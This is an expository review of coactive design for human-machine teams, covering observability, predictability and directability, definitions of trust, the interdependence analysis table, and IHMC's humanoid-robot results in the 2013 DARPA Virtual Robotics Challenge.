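# Observability, Predictability and Directability in Human-AI Teams, and How Directability Affects Trust

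## Background on joint work between people and machines

Coactive design is a method for designing robots and software that work jointly with people. Matthew Johnson and colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition developed it with researchers at Delft University of Technology between about 2010 and 2014. It requires every partner in the work, human or machine, to let the others see what it is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability). People are often said to trust a machine more when they can direct it, and to become wary and overcautious when they cannot.

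*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) illustrates its method with a task from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA and based on jobs that might come up after a disaster. A remote operator had to get a simulated humanoid robot, Atlas, to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The robot and the operator had different abilities. The robot could not recognise a hose. The operator could do so easily, but only through the robot's sensors and with a network delay of at least half a second. Because of the delay, the operator could contribute little to balance, so the robot had to walk on its own. Either could position the hand for the grasp, but not reliably. The robot also could not check its own grip, so the operator had to look.

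Herbert Clark, who studied how people manage conversation, used the term "joint activity" for a sustained series of actions in which what each party does depends on what the other does. His standard example contrasts playing a solo with playing a duet. A pianist may play the same notes in both, but in the duet she also has to listen, keep time with the other player and signal what is coming.

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended the idea of joint activity from conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. For an activity to be joint, the parties must intend to work together and their work must be interdependent, meaning that each relies on the other to manage what the task demands. Two researchers who each write half a paper and staple the halves together don't meet the second condition, because they have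 only worked in parallel.

The example of a convoy shows how much extra work joint activity brings. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and agrees to lead, but leading him takes more than knowing the way. She has to drive more slowly, avoid weaving through traffic, and pass up the shorter route if it is too complicated for Bob to follow. She also has to tell him if she wants to drop out.

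### Dividing tasks, and what that leaves out

Most earlier approaches to joint work began by dividing it between people and machines. In function allocation, a designer breaks a job into tasks and gives each one to whichever party does it better. The classic aid is Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines each do better. In supervisory control, a person hands tasks to machines and then monitors the machines. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed this approach in 1978 after studying remotely operated underwater robots.

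Sheridan and Verplank also drew up ten levels of automation, which later writers condensed into a short list and came to treat as levels of autonomy. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting for approval or a veto, and reports less to the human afterwards at each level, down to nothing at level 10.

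A fixed level of automation suits only some moments of a job, so researchers then tried changing the allocation of work while the system was running, under names such as adjustable autonomy and adaptive automation. Johnson and Bradshaw, who had worked on such systems for years, found it hard to know what to adjust and when, and even harder to predict how a change would affect the rest of the system.

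Their central objection comes from organisation theory. James March and Herbert Simon wrote of the problem of assigning tasks to people that, "if taken literally, problems of coordination are eliminated". A list of who does what leaves out how one person's work affects another's. Suppose a designer gives "recognise the hose" to the operator and "grasp the hose" to the robot. This list omits two pieces of work that somebody has to design for. The operator's recognition is useless until the hose's position reaches the robot in a form its software can use, and the grasp is not finished until the operator has checked it and can do something about a bad one.

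Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, examined the levels and found several faults. One is that the single scale treats two meanings of "autonomy" as one. The first meaning is self-sufficiency, or getting by without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does in a room. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, of which NASA's tightly controlled Mars rover had little. A machine at level 6 may be able to do the entire task, and so be fully self-sufficient, but have no self-directedness because a human starts and approves everything.

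A machine's place on the scale also depends on how narrowly the task is defined, and nearly any machine is fully autonomous if the task is narrow enough. For example, a driverless car that can follow a road but cannot handle traffic is semi-autonomous at driving but fully autonomous at following empty roads.

Johnson and colleagues identify a gap in directability at level 6. The computer is supposed to inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the functions that go with the level, such as requesting options, approving an action and asking for a report, include no function for stopping. They blame the habit of treating work as a neat sequence of steps, when the human here must watch and judge while the machine acts.

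These arguments are conceptual rather than experimental, and they weaken the condensed list more than its source, Sheridan and Verplank's original table. That table had separate columns for human and computer, with arrows between them, and covered only a single decision. Sheridan and Verplank also expected that smarter computers would increase the need for good interaction between people and machines. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Coactive design also still divides tasks. Its main worksheet, the interdependence analysis table, breaks a job into subtasks in the ordinary way and then adds who could help whom.

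### How two requirements became three

The requirements of observability, predictability and directability are older than coactive design. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) wrote *How to make automated systems team players* in response to the habit of blaming "human error" when a person and a machine perform badly together. In their view, many such systems work only because resourceful people make up for machines that give them too little information. They asked designers to build in two properties from the beginning. Observability, which included predictability, lets users see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability lets users redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in.

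Two years later, in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) named four things people need when they collaborate: an agreement, often unspoken, to work together (the "Basic Compact"); mutual predictability; mutual directability; and common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share and maintain. Klein and colleagues derived ten challenges for machines from these needs. The 2014 paper on coactive design later sorted most of the ten under its three requirements.

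| Challenge for the machine (2004) | Place in coactive design (2014) |
|---|---|
| 1. Enter into the agreement to work together | Predictability |
| 2. Model what the other participants intend and do | Predictability |
| 3. Be predictable, and predict others | Predictability |
| 4. Be directable | Directability |
| 5. Make its own status and intentions obvious | Observability |
| 6. Interpret other participants' signals | Observability |
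| 7. Negotiate goals | Directability |
| 8. Plan collaboratively | Runs through the whole approach |
| 9. Help to manage attention | Observability |
| 10. Help to keep down the cost of coordinating | No direct counterpart |

An aviation case from the 2004 paper shows why observability, predictability and directability are hard to treat separately. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. The pilots may learn of the trouble only when the autopilot is close to the limit of what it can correct, so they take over late and unprepared. Being able to intervene earlier was of little use to them because they did not know there was a reason to.

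The same paper contains an early form of the link to trust. It observes that people readily hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings they can see, but are reluctant to trust complex agents to the same degree. It adds that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable, and so harder to trust.

The definitions in Johnson and colleagues' 2014 paper are the ones most later work starts from. Each runs in both directions between the partners.

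*Observability* means making relevant aspects of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to others. It also includes being able to read others' signals. In the hose task, for example, the operator can see how the robot's hand sits against the hose.

*Predictability* means acting regularly enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own. For example, the operator of a predictable robot knows where its arm will go before it moves.

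*Directability* means being able to influence a partner's behaviour and to be influenced in turn. Influence can take the form of orders, suggestions, warnings, or information that one partner shares expecting the other to act differently. For example, when an operator corrects a robot's estimate of where a hose lies, the robot reaches for the new position.

The 2014 definition of directability is broad, which matters for any claim about the effects of directability. A stop button gives an operator directability, and so does a remark that the floor is wet. Challenge 4 of 2004 required only that machines accept direction from people, but under the 2014 definition a machine may also direct the human.

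Coactive design no longer treats common ground separately, because what the partners need to know in common follows from how they depend on one another. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops questionnaires for rating an AI partner, still uses the older trio of common ground, mutual predictability and directability.

Researchers are now applying the coactive version to AI agents as well as robots. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) starts from it to address work that passes among several people and agents, who may never be active at the same time. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) restates the three requirements for office work, but warns that researchers still dispute whether meeting them makes an AI system a teammate. It also cites earlier research in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than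 the better of the human or the AI working alone.

### What trust means here

Research on trust in machines borrows heavily from research on trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) provides the most widely used definition. It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important. This willingness must hold "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

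Trust involves a willingness to take a risk, which distinguishes it from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they do not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. The employee runs little risk, so the cooperation is weak evidence of trust. Predictability is not enough either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, nobody will risk bringing any, because they can predict the punishment.

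Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in a party that would justify trusting it with a given task. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed qualities to three. Ability is skill in a particular area, so someone might trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. The three can vary separately. For example, a mentor may be skilled and honest but feel no particular loyalty to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake.

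It is unclear how far the 1995 definition of trust applies to a robot holding a hose, because it concerns a party that seems to act with a will of its own, and benevolence is hard to attribute to a grasping routine. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) widens the definition to cover machines. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. It bases trust in machines on performance, process and purpose, which are roughly what the automation does, how it works and why its designers made it.

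Trust can be defined as an attitude or, slightly differently, as a willingness. Either way, it comes before reliance, which is the act of handing over a task. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice, so a tired operator may hand over a task to a machine they have doubts about. A study that records only how often people use a machine measures reliance, and any conclusion about trust requires a further inference.

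Trust calibration is the match between how far someone trusts a party and how trustworthy that party is. People can trust too much or too little. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Calibration can also involve partial trust, where a person trusts one function of a machine but not another, or trusts the machine only under supervision.

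A committee of the US National Academies noted in *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) that studies conflict on whether well-calibrated trust improves joint performance. Calibration helps little if the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, because it then makes little difference which of them one relies on.

The committee also argued that research had concentrated on making AI systems transparent and explainable, and that people need to be able to direct them too. In 2022, twenty years after Christoffersen and Woods asked for directable machines, it listed the effect of directability on trust among six objectives for future research.

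Given these definitions, it is not obvious whether the power to direct a teammate raises trust in it. An operator who can correct the robot's hand in mid-grasp may come to expect more of the robot and give it more of the job. But the operator may also trust the robot no more than before and hand over the grasp only because they can always correct it. Under the 1995 definition, the ability to correct the robot reduces risk, and relying on the robot for that reason is not trust. Another question is what people do when they cannot direct a teammate.

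## How coactive design turns interdependence into requirements

Coactive design starts from the reasons one party needs another. A designer uses those reasons to work out what each party has to see, anticipate and influence, which become the requirements for observability, predictability and directability. Johnson and colleagues begin their 2014 account with definitions because earlier writers had used "dependence" and "interdependence" in several senses, sometimes as synonyms.

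### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

*Capacity* is the full set of knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a party needs to do an activity competently by itself. For example, a robot that fetches cans of soda has to plan a route to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles, open the door and pick up the can. It has to know where it and the refrigerator are, and what the right can looks like. It also needs energy and time, so a robot with all the skills still lacks the capacity if its battery is nearly flat, or if someone wants the drink within 30 seconds and it cannot move that fast.

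*Dependence* means lacking a capacity that an activity requires in a given context, and *independence* means having it. Neither definition involves another party, so a robot that cannot open the refrigerator is dependent even when it is alone in the building.

*Interdependence* is the set of complementary relationships that parties use to manage their dependencies in joint activity. A full description of such a relationship includes a reason and a remedy. The reason may be a gap in capacity or a rule, such as one that forbids a robot to act without permission. The remedy is the mechanism the designer builds in response.

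This differs from the everyday meaning of interdependence, in which each party needs the other. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a train. A cargo car cannot move without an engine, but the engine can move without the car and relies on it only because their joint job is to haul cargo. The relationship is complementary in that the coupling has to fit at both ends and both ends have to bear the load.

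A remedy can also create a new need. A guide dog makes up for a blind person's inability to see the way, but because the dog leads, the person needs some way to control where it goes. This need for directability comes from accepting the dog's help. Johnson and colleagues describe such effects as cascading. A dependency prompts a relationship, which brings new dependencies that may call for further relationships. Something similar happens when a machine takes over a job that a person still wants done in a particular way.

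Dependencies can be hard or soft. The parties must manage *hard* dependencies to carry out the joint activity, as when a load is too heavy for one of them to lift. *Soft* dependencies are opportunities to do the work better, though the parties could manage without them, as when someone tells a colleague they are running late or offers to pick up a prescription for them. Analysts who look only for missing capacities will therefore overlook soft interdependence, and Johnson and colleagues think that much of robotics has done so. They also suggest that handling it well often separates great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation and do not measure it.

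The line between hard and soft interdependence is less firm than the definitions imply, because it depends on what counts as doing a job competently. If a robot recognises the right container nine times out of ten, a person's help is optional when the containers hold coffee but close to essential when they hold medicine.

### A model with two full partners

The coactive system model builds on *collaborative control*, which Terrence Fong developed in his 2001 doctoral thesis on driving robots remotely. *Robot as Partner*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, describes the kind of problem collaborative control addresses. A robot driving forward gets conflicting readings from its range sensors and cannot tell whether something is in the way. A conventional robot can wait for the path to clear, which may never happen. It can look for a way round, which may use up time and power, or it can drive on and risk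 damage. Under collaborative control, the robot can also send the operator a picture and ask whether the path is clear.

Fong described the operator's answer as closing a loop, meaning that the human makes a decision on the robot's behalf. In supervisory control, a person closes the command loop. Fong also let the person close the perception loop, by answering questions such as "Are these rocks?", and the cognition loop, by answering questions such as "Can I drive through?" The help was soft, because the robot made the decision itself if no answer arrived in time. To represent this, Fong had to show the robot's internal processes, since a diagram of the robot as a single box can't show where the operator's answers enter.

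Johnson and colleagues kept that insight and extended the model. Fong treated the human as a resource that supplies the robot with information, much as the robot's other modules do. The coactive model treats the human as a full actor who can sense and act on the world directly and whose internal processes a machine might support, so the human and the machine can help each other.

Help can also reach any internal process, including sensing and acting. A friend who mentions having seen the book you want in a local shop has done some sensing for you, and a stranger who holds a door open has done some acting. Help with one process can then affect others. A new observation may change a plan or make someone reinterpret what they saw earlier.

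The most important extension separates teamwork from taskwork. The model places an interface, in the general sense of a boundary between two systems, between the human and the robot. Observability, predictability and directability belong to this interface, and the designer may describe the internal workings of the human and the robot in any suitable way. The 2014 illustration pairs a robot that senses, plans and acts with a human who has beliefs, desires and intentions, but the model does not rely on either description.

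The three requirements apply to the robot's algorithms as well as to the operator's display. If an operator needs to correct a route, the route planner must be able to accept the correction, however good the display is.

The contrast with Fong is somewhat overdrawn. *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, reports a test in which the robot searched for rocks by colour and alerted the human whenever it found a candidate, so it was already doing some of the human's perceiving. Their robots also kept a rough profile of the operator's skill. The coactive model makes help from robot to human a regular part of the design.

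### The interdependence analysis table

The coactive design method has three processes, which designers usually repeat several times: identification, selection and implementation, and evaluation of change. In identification, the designer works out who could do each part of the job and who could help, and records this in an interdependence analysis table. Filling in the table requires an ordinary task analysis, knowledge of the team members and their abilities, and some idea of the conditions in which they will work.

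The columns on the far left break the job into tasks and subtasks. The next column lists the capacities each subtask requires, such as sensing an object, interpreting it, making a decision or carrying out an action. A subtask may need several capacities, and each capacity gets its own row.

The remaining columns come in sets, each representing one way of dividing the roles. The first column in a set is for the performer, the party with primary responsibility for the work, and the others are for the supporters. In a team of one robot and one operator, the robot might perform and the operator support in the first set, with the roles reversed in the second.

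The analyst then colours each cell. The same four colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task, as when a robot can find its way round an office without help | Could make the work more efficient, as when a robot finds the shortest route faster than a person |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability, as when a robot sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug | Could make the work more reliable, as when a person helps to identify the mug |
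| Orange | Has some capacity but not enough, as when a robot can lift 50 pounds and the load is heavier | Provides help that the performer must have, such as lifting part of the load |
| Red | Has no capacity, as when a robot has no means of opening a door | Cannot help, so the performer must work alone |

A performer has a limitation if its cell is any colour but green. A supporter's cell marks a possible relationship unless it is red. The relationship is hard if the cell is orange and soft if it is yellow or green. The analyst first looks for a party that lacks a capacity and another that can supply it, then for an unreliable performer and a party that could back it up. The analyst also looks for two parties with overlapping abilities, even if neither needs help, because one may be able to speed up the other's work.

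The table lists options, and the designer chooses among them. The designer first decides which relationships to support, and only then asks who must observe what, who must predict what, and who must be able to direct whom.

### A worked example: the robot and the obstacle

Johnson and colleagues demonstrate this derivation on Fong's robot. The robot can avoid obstacles, but it cannot always reliably judge whether it could drive through one, because tall grass and a rock may produce similar sensor readings. Its cell as performer is therefore yellow in the row for interpreting the obstacle. The human's cell as supporter is also yellow, because a person who looks at the obstacle can make the judgement more reliable.

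Suppose the designer decides to support this relationship. The remote human cannot interpret an obstacle without sensing it, so observability requires the robot to make the obstacle visible to them. Directability requires that the human's judgement can change what the robot does, since it is of no use otherwise. Predictability requires the robot to reliably notify the human when it needs help, before it proceeds. Otherwise, the human would have to watch the robot all the time or risk missing the moment when it needs help.

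All three requirements follow from the designer's decision to let the human help with interpretation rather than have the robot judge alone. The analyst can trace the observability and directability requirements to particular cells in the table and to the order of the steps, but Johnson and colleagues describe the predictability requirement as implied, so the analyst has to infer it.

Selection and implementation come next. Fong's solution ran on a handheld computer. When the robot was unsure about an obstacle, the screen showed a camera image with a yes-or-no question, and the answer determined whether the robot drove on. The image met the observability requirement, the answer met the directability requirement, and the rule that the robot would ask when unsure met the predictability requirement. In a test, Fong and colleagues put a cardboard cat in the robot's path in an office. The robot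 detected an obstacle with its sonar, stopped, sent a picture and asked whether it could drive through. The operator answered yes, and it continued without delay.

A single yes or no gives the operator very little directability, because it cannot be used to steer the robot, change its speed or suggest another route. Johnson and colleagues nevertheless call the solution "clearly sufficient", and sufficiency is the main standard by which they judge a mechanism. They tell designers to provide enough of each of the three properties for the relationships they have chosen to support, rather than to maximise or minimise them. A constant video stream would show the operator more than the occasional picture, but the operator would then have to watch it.

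Fong's user study gives some support for this restraint. Fong and colleagues watched and interviewed people as they explored a cluttered space with a robot that asked them for help. Questions without enough detail were hard to answer, so too little observability was a problem. But people could also tire of the questions, especially experts, who were less satisfied than novices but found that the dialogue kept them involved. Novices said it helped them considerably to understand the robot's difficulties.

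How much is enough also depends on who is helping. Fong's system scored each type of user for accuracy and expertise, and set minimum scores for each question. "Can I drive through?" required 50 on both scales. Novices scored 30 and 30, scientists 50 and 100, and experts 100 and 100, so the robot would ask a scientist or an expert but not a novice. An operator's power to direct the robot therefore depended on the scores the designers had assigned in advance to that type of user. A table with one column for "the human" would not show this difference, but the method allows separate columns for different roles.

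The standard of sufficiency sets a goal but doesn't specify how to measure it. The survey *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) describes directability as a range from infrequent or coarse control to continuous, fine control. It lists the amount of each property that different tasks require as an open research question.

### Checking what a change has done

After adding a mechanism, the designer has to recheck the rest of the system, because the mechanism may have changed other relationships. Johnson and colleagues link this process, evaluation of change, to what Christoffersen and Woods called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave everything else as it was.

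The yes-or-no dialogue, for example, solved the problem of the doubtful obstacle but created new problems. Several parts of the robot, or several robots, might send questions at once, so Fong and colleagues built a query manager to put the urgent ones first and discard those that had expired. Operators could give wrong answers, so the robot might have to weigh an answer against other information instead of simply acting on it. Testing also became harder because the robot's behaviour now varied with the situation and the person answering, which made failures more difficult to reproduce and trace to a cause.

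These are cascading dependencies, like those in the guide-dog example. Some require new rows in the table, and others may change an existing colour. An operator who has answered forty questions in an hour may no longer give reliable support. In the robotics competition, Johnson's team had to revise a grasping script that had removed the operator's chance to check the grip. Once the relationships look acceptable, the design goes through conventional human factors and performance tests.

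### How well the method holds up

The colours are less exact than they look. A robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 and one that succeeds 60 times in 100 could both be yellow, and the boundary between yellow and orange depends on what the analyst thinks the task demands. The 2014 paper reports no test of whether two analysts would colour the same table the same way. The ratings also depend on the equipment available at the time. A remote operator cannot recognise an object without a video link, so the operator's cell may change colour once the link is built.

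Later engineers have adapted the colours. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) analyses how an operator and a humanoid robot approach a task and open a door. It replaces the table with a branching diagram in which arrows show dependencies and the flow of information. Green marks a component that generally works well, red marks one that is missing or never works, and orange marks one so weak that whatever depends on it suffers. The arrows let engineers trace the effects of a weak component through the system, which is difficult in a table of separate rows.

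Another difficulty is the size of the table. If every member takes a turn as performer while all the others support, a team of two needs four ratings for each required capacity, and a team of five needs 25. For a job with 40 required capacities, that is 160 ratings for the team of two and 1,000 for the team of five. Designers can leave out alternatives they consider unrealistic, but they then risk missing some of the less obvious relationships the table is meant to reveal.

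Even with a complete and accurate table, the designer still has to choose the mechanisms, and Johnson and colleagues expect that choice to remain "more of an art than a science". They accept that a creative designer could have invented their team's mechanisms without the method, but claim that it provides a repeatable procedure and reasonable criteria for judging the result. The repeatability is harder to accept than the criteria, because the result depends heavily on the analyst's ratings and the designer's invention.

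The 2024 survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* criticises coactive design for its lack of attention to robustness and security. The criticism about robustness seems too strong, because the yellow cells are meant to identify unreliable performance and someone who can make up for it. Security is a real gap, because the table has no place for someone who might use a channel meant for helping to do harm. For example, a robot that drives forward when it receives a "yes" may do so no matter who sent it.

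The table also focuses on exchanges between particular parties, so it can miss effects that spread through a workplace. *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management* addresses this by first mapping interactions across the whole warehouse with a safety technique called the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. It then applies interdependence analysis to individual exchanges between people and robots.

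Researchers at the Florida institute where coactive design began have since tried to turn the analysis into something that software can run. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) introduces joint activity graphs, which describe an activity through five elements:

- the smaller activities that make it up, each of which is a graph of its own
- a rule for combining their results
- the inputs
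- the outputs
- the links that carry one activity's output to another's input

In Fong's example, the image produced by "sense the obstacle" would be an input to "judge whether it is passable". Software that follows the graph could then determine that whoever makes that judgment needs the image.

The graph deliberately leaves out who is on the team and what strategy they follow, so it can still be used when a member drops out or changes role. The researchers demonstrated it in games of capture the flag played by mixed teams of aerial and ground vehicles. The graph addresses a weakness of the original worksheet, which guides designers but can't be used by the machines while they work.

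The original method is also still in use. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis on robots that walk and handle objects, draws on it for the interfaces that expert operators use to write and supervise a robot's behaviours.

### The dispute over novelty

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, took the argument to a wider audience in *AI Magazine*. They defined teaming intelligence as the knowledge, skills and strategies needed to manage interdependence, such as knowing what information to share and when to ask for help. They wrote that teaming intelligence had "not yet received significant attention from the AI community".

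Four researchers who had spent much of their careers on the subject objected in a letter titled *The Case for Teamwork* (Cohen, Grosz and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that the case was neither new nor as neglected as the article suggested, and that they and many others had been making it for three decades. Their reading list goes back to 1988 and includes formal theories of joint plans and commitments, computational models of teamwork, working systems, and earlier articles from *AI Magazine* itself.

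Johnson and Alonso Vera, a researcher at NASA, replied in the same issue that they had not claimed the research was new and had not set out to survey it. They were concerned with systems in use, many of which still worked poorly with people, and they were writing for engineers and AI researchers who did not yet see why teamwork mattered.

The letter is right about the history. The article's opening sentence refers to the attention of the AI community, and the letter lists three decades of it. The reply makes a narrower claim about what engineers build, which the letter's list does not refute. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites reviews that still found research on human-AI teams centred on technology and only weakly connected to theories of teamwork. This is consistent with both sides, since the theories exist but many people who build or study these systems make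 little use of them.

The letter was about the 2019 article, but it also bears on coactive design. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 what they had taken from Clark, Fong and the ten challenges, but they did not cite Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner's work on joint plans or Philip Cohen's work on joint action. The 2022 paper on joint activity graphs acknowledges drawing heavily on TÆMS, Keith Decker's earlier framework for coordinating small groups of software agents. TÆMS already formally described how one task can enable or facilitate another, which comes close to the distinction between hard and soft interdependence. Coactive design's more distinctive contribution is a practical way to turn a rating of who can help whom into a list of what the designer must build.

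### A later way to check designs

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, address the same gap between theory and practice at a later stage of design. They offer fourteen rules of thumb for judging whether a technology supports joint activity. The rules fall under five functions a team must perform. An evaluator tries out the technology, scores it on each rule from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), and briefly explains each score.

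| Function | What the design should provide |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Signals that people can notice and tell apart; data arranged so that patterns stand out |
| Making sense of them | Displays that match the complexity and uncertainty of the situation; data in context |
| Adapting | No more interruption than necessary; deference to people; freedom for people to become more or less involved |
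| Shifting perspective | The big picture and the details together; easy movement between viewpoints |
| Coordinating | General explanations of how the machine decides; explanations of its current decision; clear modes; predictable behaviour; signs that the machine has misread the world |

Most of the fourteen rules concern observability in some form, and one is explicitly about predictability. Directability appears mainly in the rules on adapting. The rule to "defer to people" requires that users can take full control of an automated system and that its advice does not sway their judgement too much. Jalaeian and colleagues illustrate this rule with the Boeing 737 Max. In two crashes that killed 346 people, the aircraft's automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control.

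This rule is less symmetrical than coactive design. Jalaeian and colleagues agree that good teammates direct each other, but they give people the final say because people remain responsible for the outcome. A companion rule requires that people have both the time and the means to step in, because an operator who is too busy with other work can't use an override.

The last rule in the set requires a display to help people notice that a machine has misread its surroundings, even when the machine has not detected the mistake. Fong's yes-or-no dialogue does not do this, because the robot asked for help only when it was unsure. If it confidently mistook a ditch for flat ground, it would send no picture and ask no question, and the operator would have no reason to intervene. The dialogue is sufficient for the relationship the designer chose to support, in which the operator helps with obstacles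 the robot is unsure about. A designer who also wanted protection against confident mistakes would have to add that relationship to the table and derive new requirements from it.

Jalaeian and colleagues reviewed 120 articles, then revised their rules after two rounds of feedback. In the first round, eight practitioners applied a preliminary version to five designs. In the second, thirteen others each evaluated two technologies and commented on the wording. The feedback helped make the rules clearer and more practical, but neither round tested whether following them improves joint work. Jalaeian and colleagues call for that evaluation.

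## What happened when robots were built this way

Johnson and colleagues' main evidence for coactive design in 2014 was their own team's result in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, the contest that included the hose task. DARPA ran the contest over 56 hours in June 2013. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified, although the final account of the project from IHMC, the Florida institute, *Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response with a Humanoid Robot* (2017), gives the field as 22 teams.

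Each team attempted each of three tasks five times. One was the hose task. Another was walking over mud, hills and debris, and the third was climbing into a vehicle, driving it along a road with obstacles and climbing out. DARPA did not tell the teams in advance where objects would be, what colour they would be or how stiff the valve would be to turn. A run lasted at most 30 minutes, with a network delay of at least 500 milliseconds. Each run was worth up to four points, so a perfect score was 60.

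DARPA also limited the data that could pass between operator and robot, because it wanted to encourage autonomous robots. The ranking counted data use and speed as well as points. Johnson's team decided to keep the operator closely involved anyway and accept the penalty.

| Team | Points | Falls | Data score (higher is better) | Time score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Florida institute (IHMC) | 52 | 12 | 95 | 13,813 |
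| 2. Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 | 99 | 13,545 |
| 3. MIT | 34 | 20 | 77 | 6,829 |
| 4. TRACLabs | 30 | 19 | 98 | 16,171 |
| 9. Case Western | 23 | 29 | 81 | 10,951 |

The penalty was small, since the team's data score was only four below the best. Its robot fell the same number of times as the runner-up's, but the team finished 13 points ahead. Johnson and colleagues say the score reflects how well the team recovered when things went wrong.

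### The interface for the hose task

The operator had to check each grasp but could not do so from the robot's viewpoint, because the hand covered the hose. The team therefore placed live video from the robot's position beside a three-dimensional model of the scene, built from sensor data, which the operator could view from any angle. This third-person view met the observability requirement for checking the grasp. The operator changed its angle 34 times in an average hose run and used it to issue 87% of the commands given through the two views.

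The operator also had to show the robot where the hose was, by placing a virtual hose over the real one, either on the video or in the model. The software used the virtual hose to calculate where the robot should stand and step. As the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose moved away from the sensor image of the real one, so the operator could see the error and correct the estimate by dragging the virtual hose back. The virtual hose therefore provided both observability and directability. Over the five runs, the operator made 34 of these adjustments after first placing the hose, and Johnson and colleagues think that leaving the errors uncorrected could easily have made a run fail.

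The team built virtual arms to help the operator control the robot's reaching movements. Each of the robot's arms had six joints, and setting them one at a time to put the hand in the right place is slow and confusing. With a virtual arm, the operator dragged the hand to where it should go, and the software calculated the joint angles. The virtual arm turned green if the real one could reach that position and red if it could not. This let the operator see the arm's limits, anticipate a movement before ordering it, and give the order more easily. Operators used the virtual arms for 99% of arm commands.

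The remaining 1% came from the old method of controlling individual joints, which the team had kept as a fallback. The operator used it in three of the five hose runs, and Johnson and colleagues say those three would have failed without it. How often an operator uses a mechanism is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters. Similarly, the high percentages show which tools the operator preferred, but not how many points the team would have scored with a plainer interface.

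### How the grasping script changed

The team also tried to automate part of the hose task, and got it wrong twice before finding a version that worked.

First, the engineers recorded the commands from a successful grasp and lift, then had the robot replay them. The operator had no part in the playback, so when a grasp went wrong, the script kept running. After many failures, the team judged the approach too brittle.

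The engineers then let the operator play the script one step at a time, with each movement drawn on the screen before the robot made it. This made the robot's actions observable and predictable, and the operator could stop to check the grasp. But if a step was bad, the operator could only abandon the script and record a new one.

In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a step. Each recorded command appeared on the screen as if the operator had just created it, ready to adjust. The commands were defined relative to the virtual hose rather than a fixed point in the room, so moving the virtual hose moved the whole sequence.

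The operator used 50 scripts in the five hose runs, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check progress and corrected seven steps. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered each time by retrying, adjusting or using another method.

This episode is more informative about directability than the final ranking is, because the team, robot and task stayed the same while what the operator could do changed. In the second version, the operator could foresee problems but had no good way to deal with them. The comparison is still informal, because Johnson and colleagues give no success rates for the first two versions and the rest of the software was changing during the same months. They also do not say how many of the corrected scripts would have failed without the correction.

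### How much of the win was due to the method

Johnson and colleagues credit coactive design with flexibility, resilience and quicker development. Their example of resilience comes from the driving task, when the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back away from a building. The automatic routine for selecting reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what was wrong and engaged reverse another way.

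The teams had only nine months to prepare, so Johnson's team saved time by leaving hose recognition to the operator and put the effort into the robot's walking.

The scores for the separate tasks complicate this explanation. IHMC reports that its team earned all 20 points for walking, 19 for the hose and 13 for driving. Its walking interface was a good example of coactive design. The operator chose the route, the robot kept its balance, and the screen coloured each planned footstep by how risky it looked. But the team had tackled walking first because it already had strong walking algorithms and its own simulation software. A team with the same background and a different design method might also have scored well on walking.

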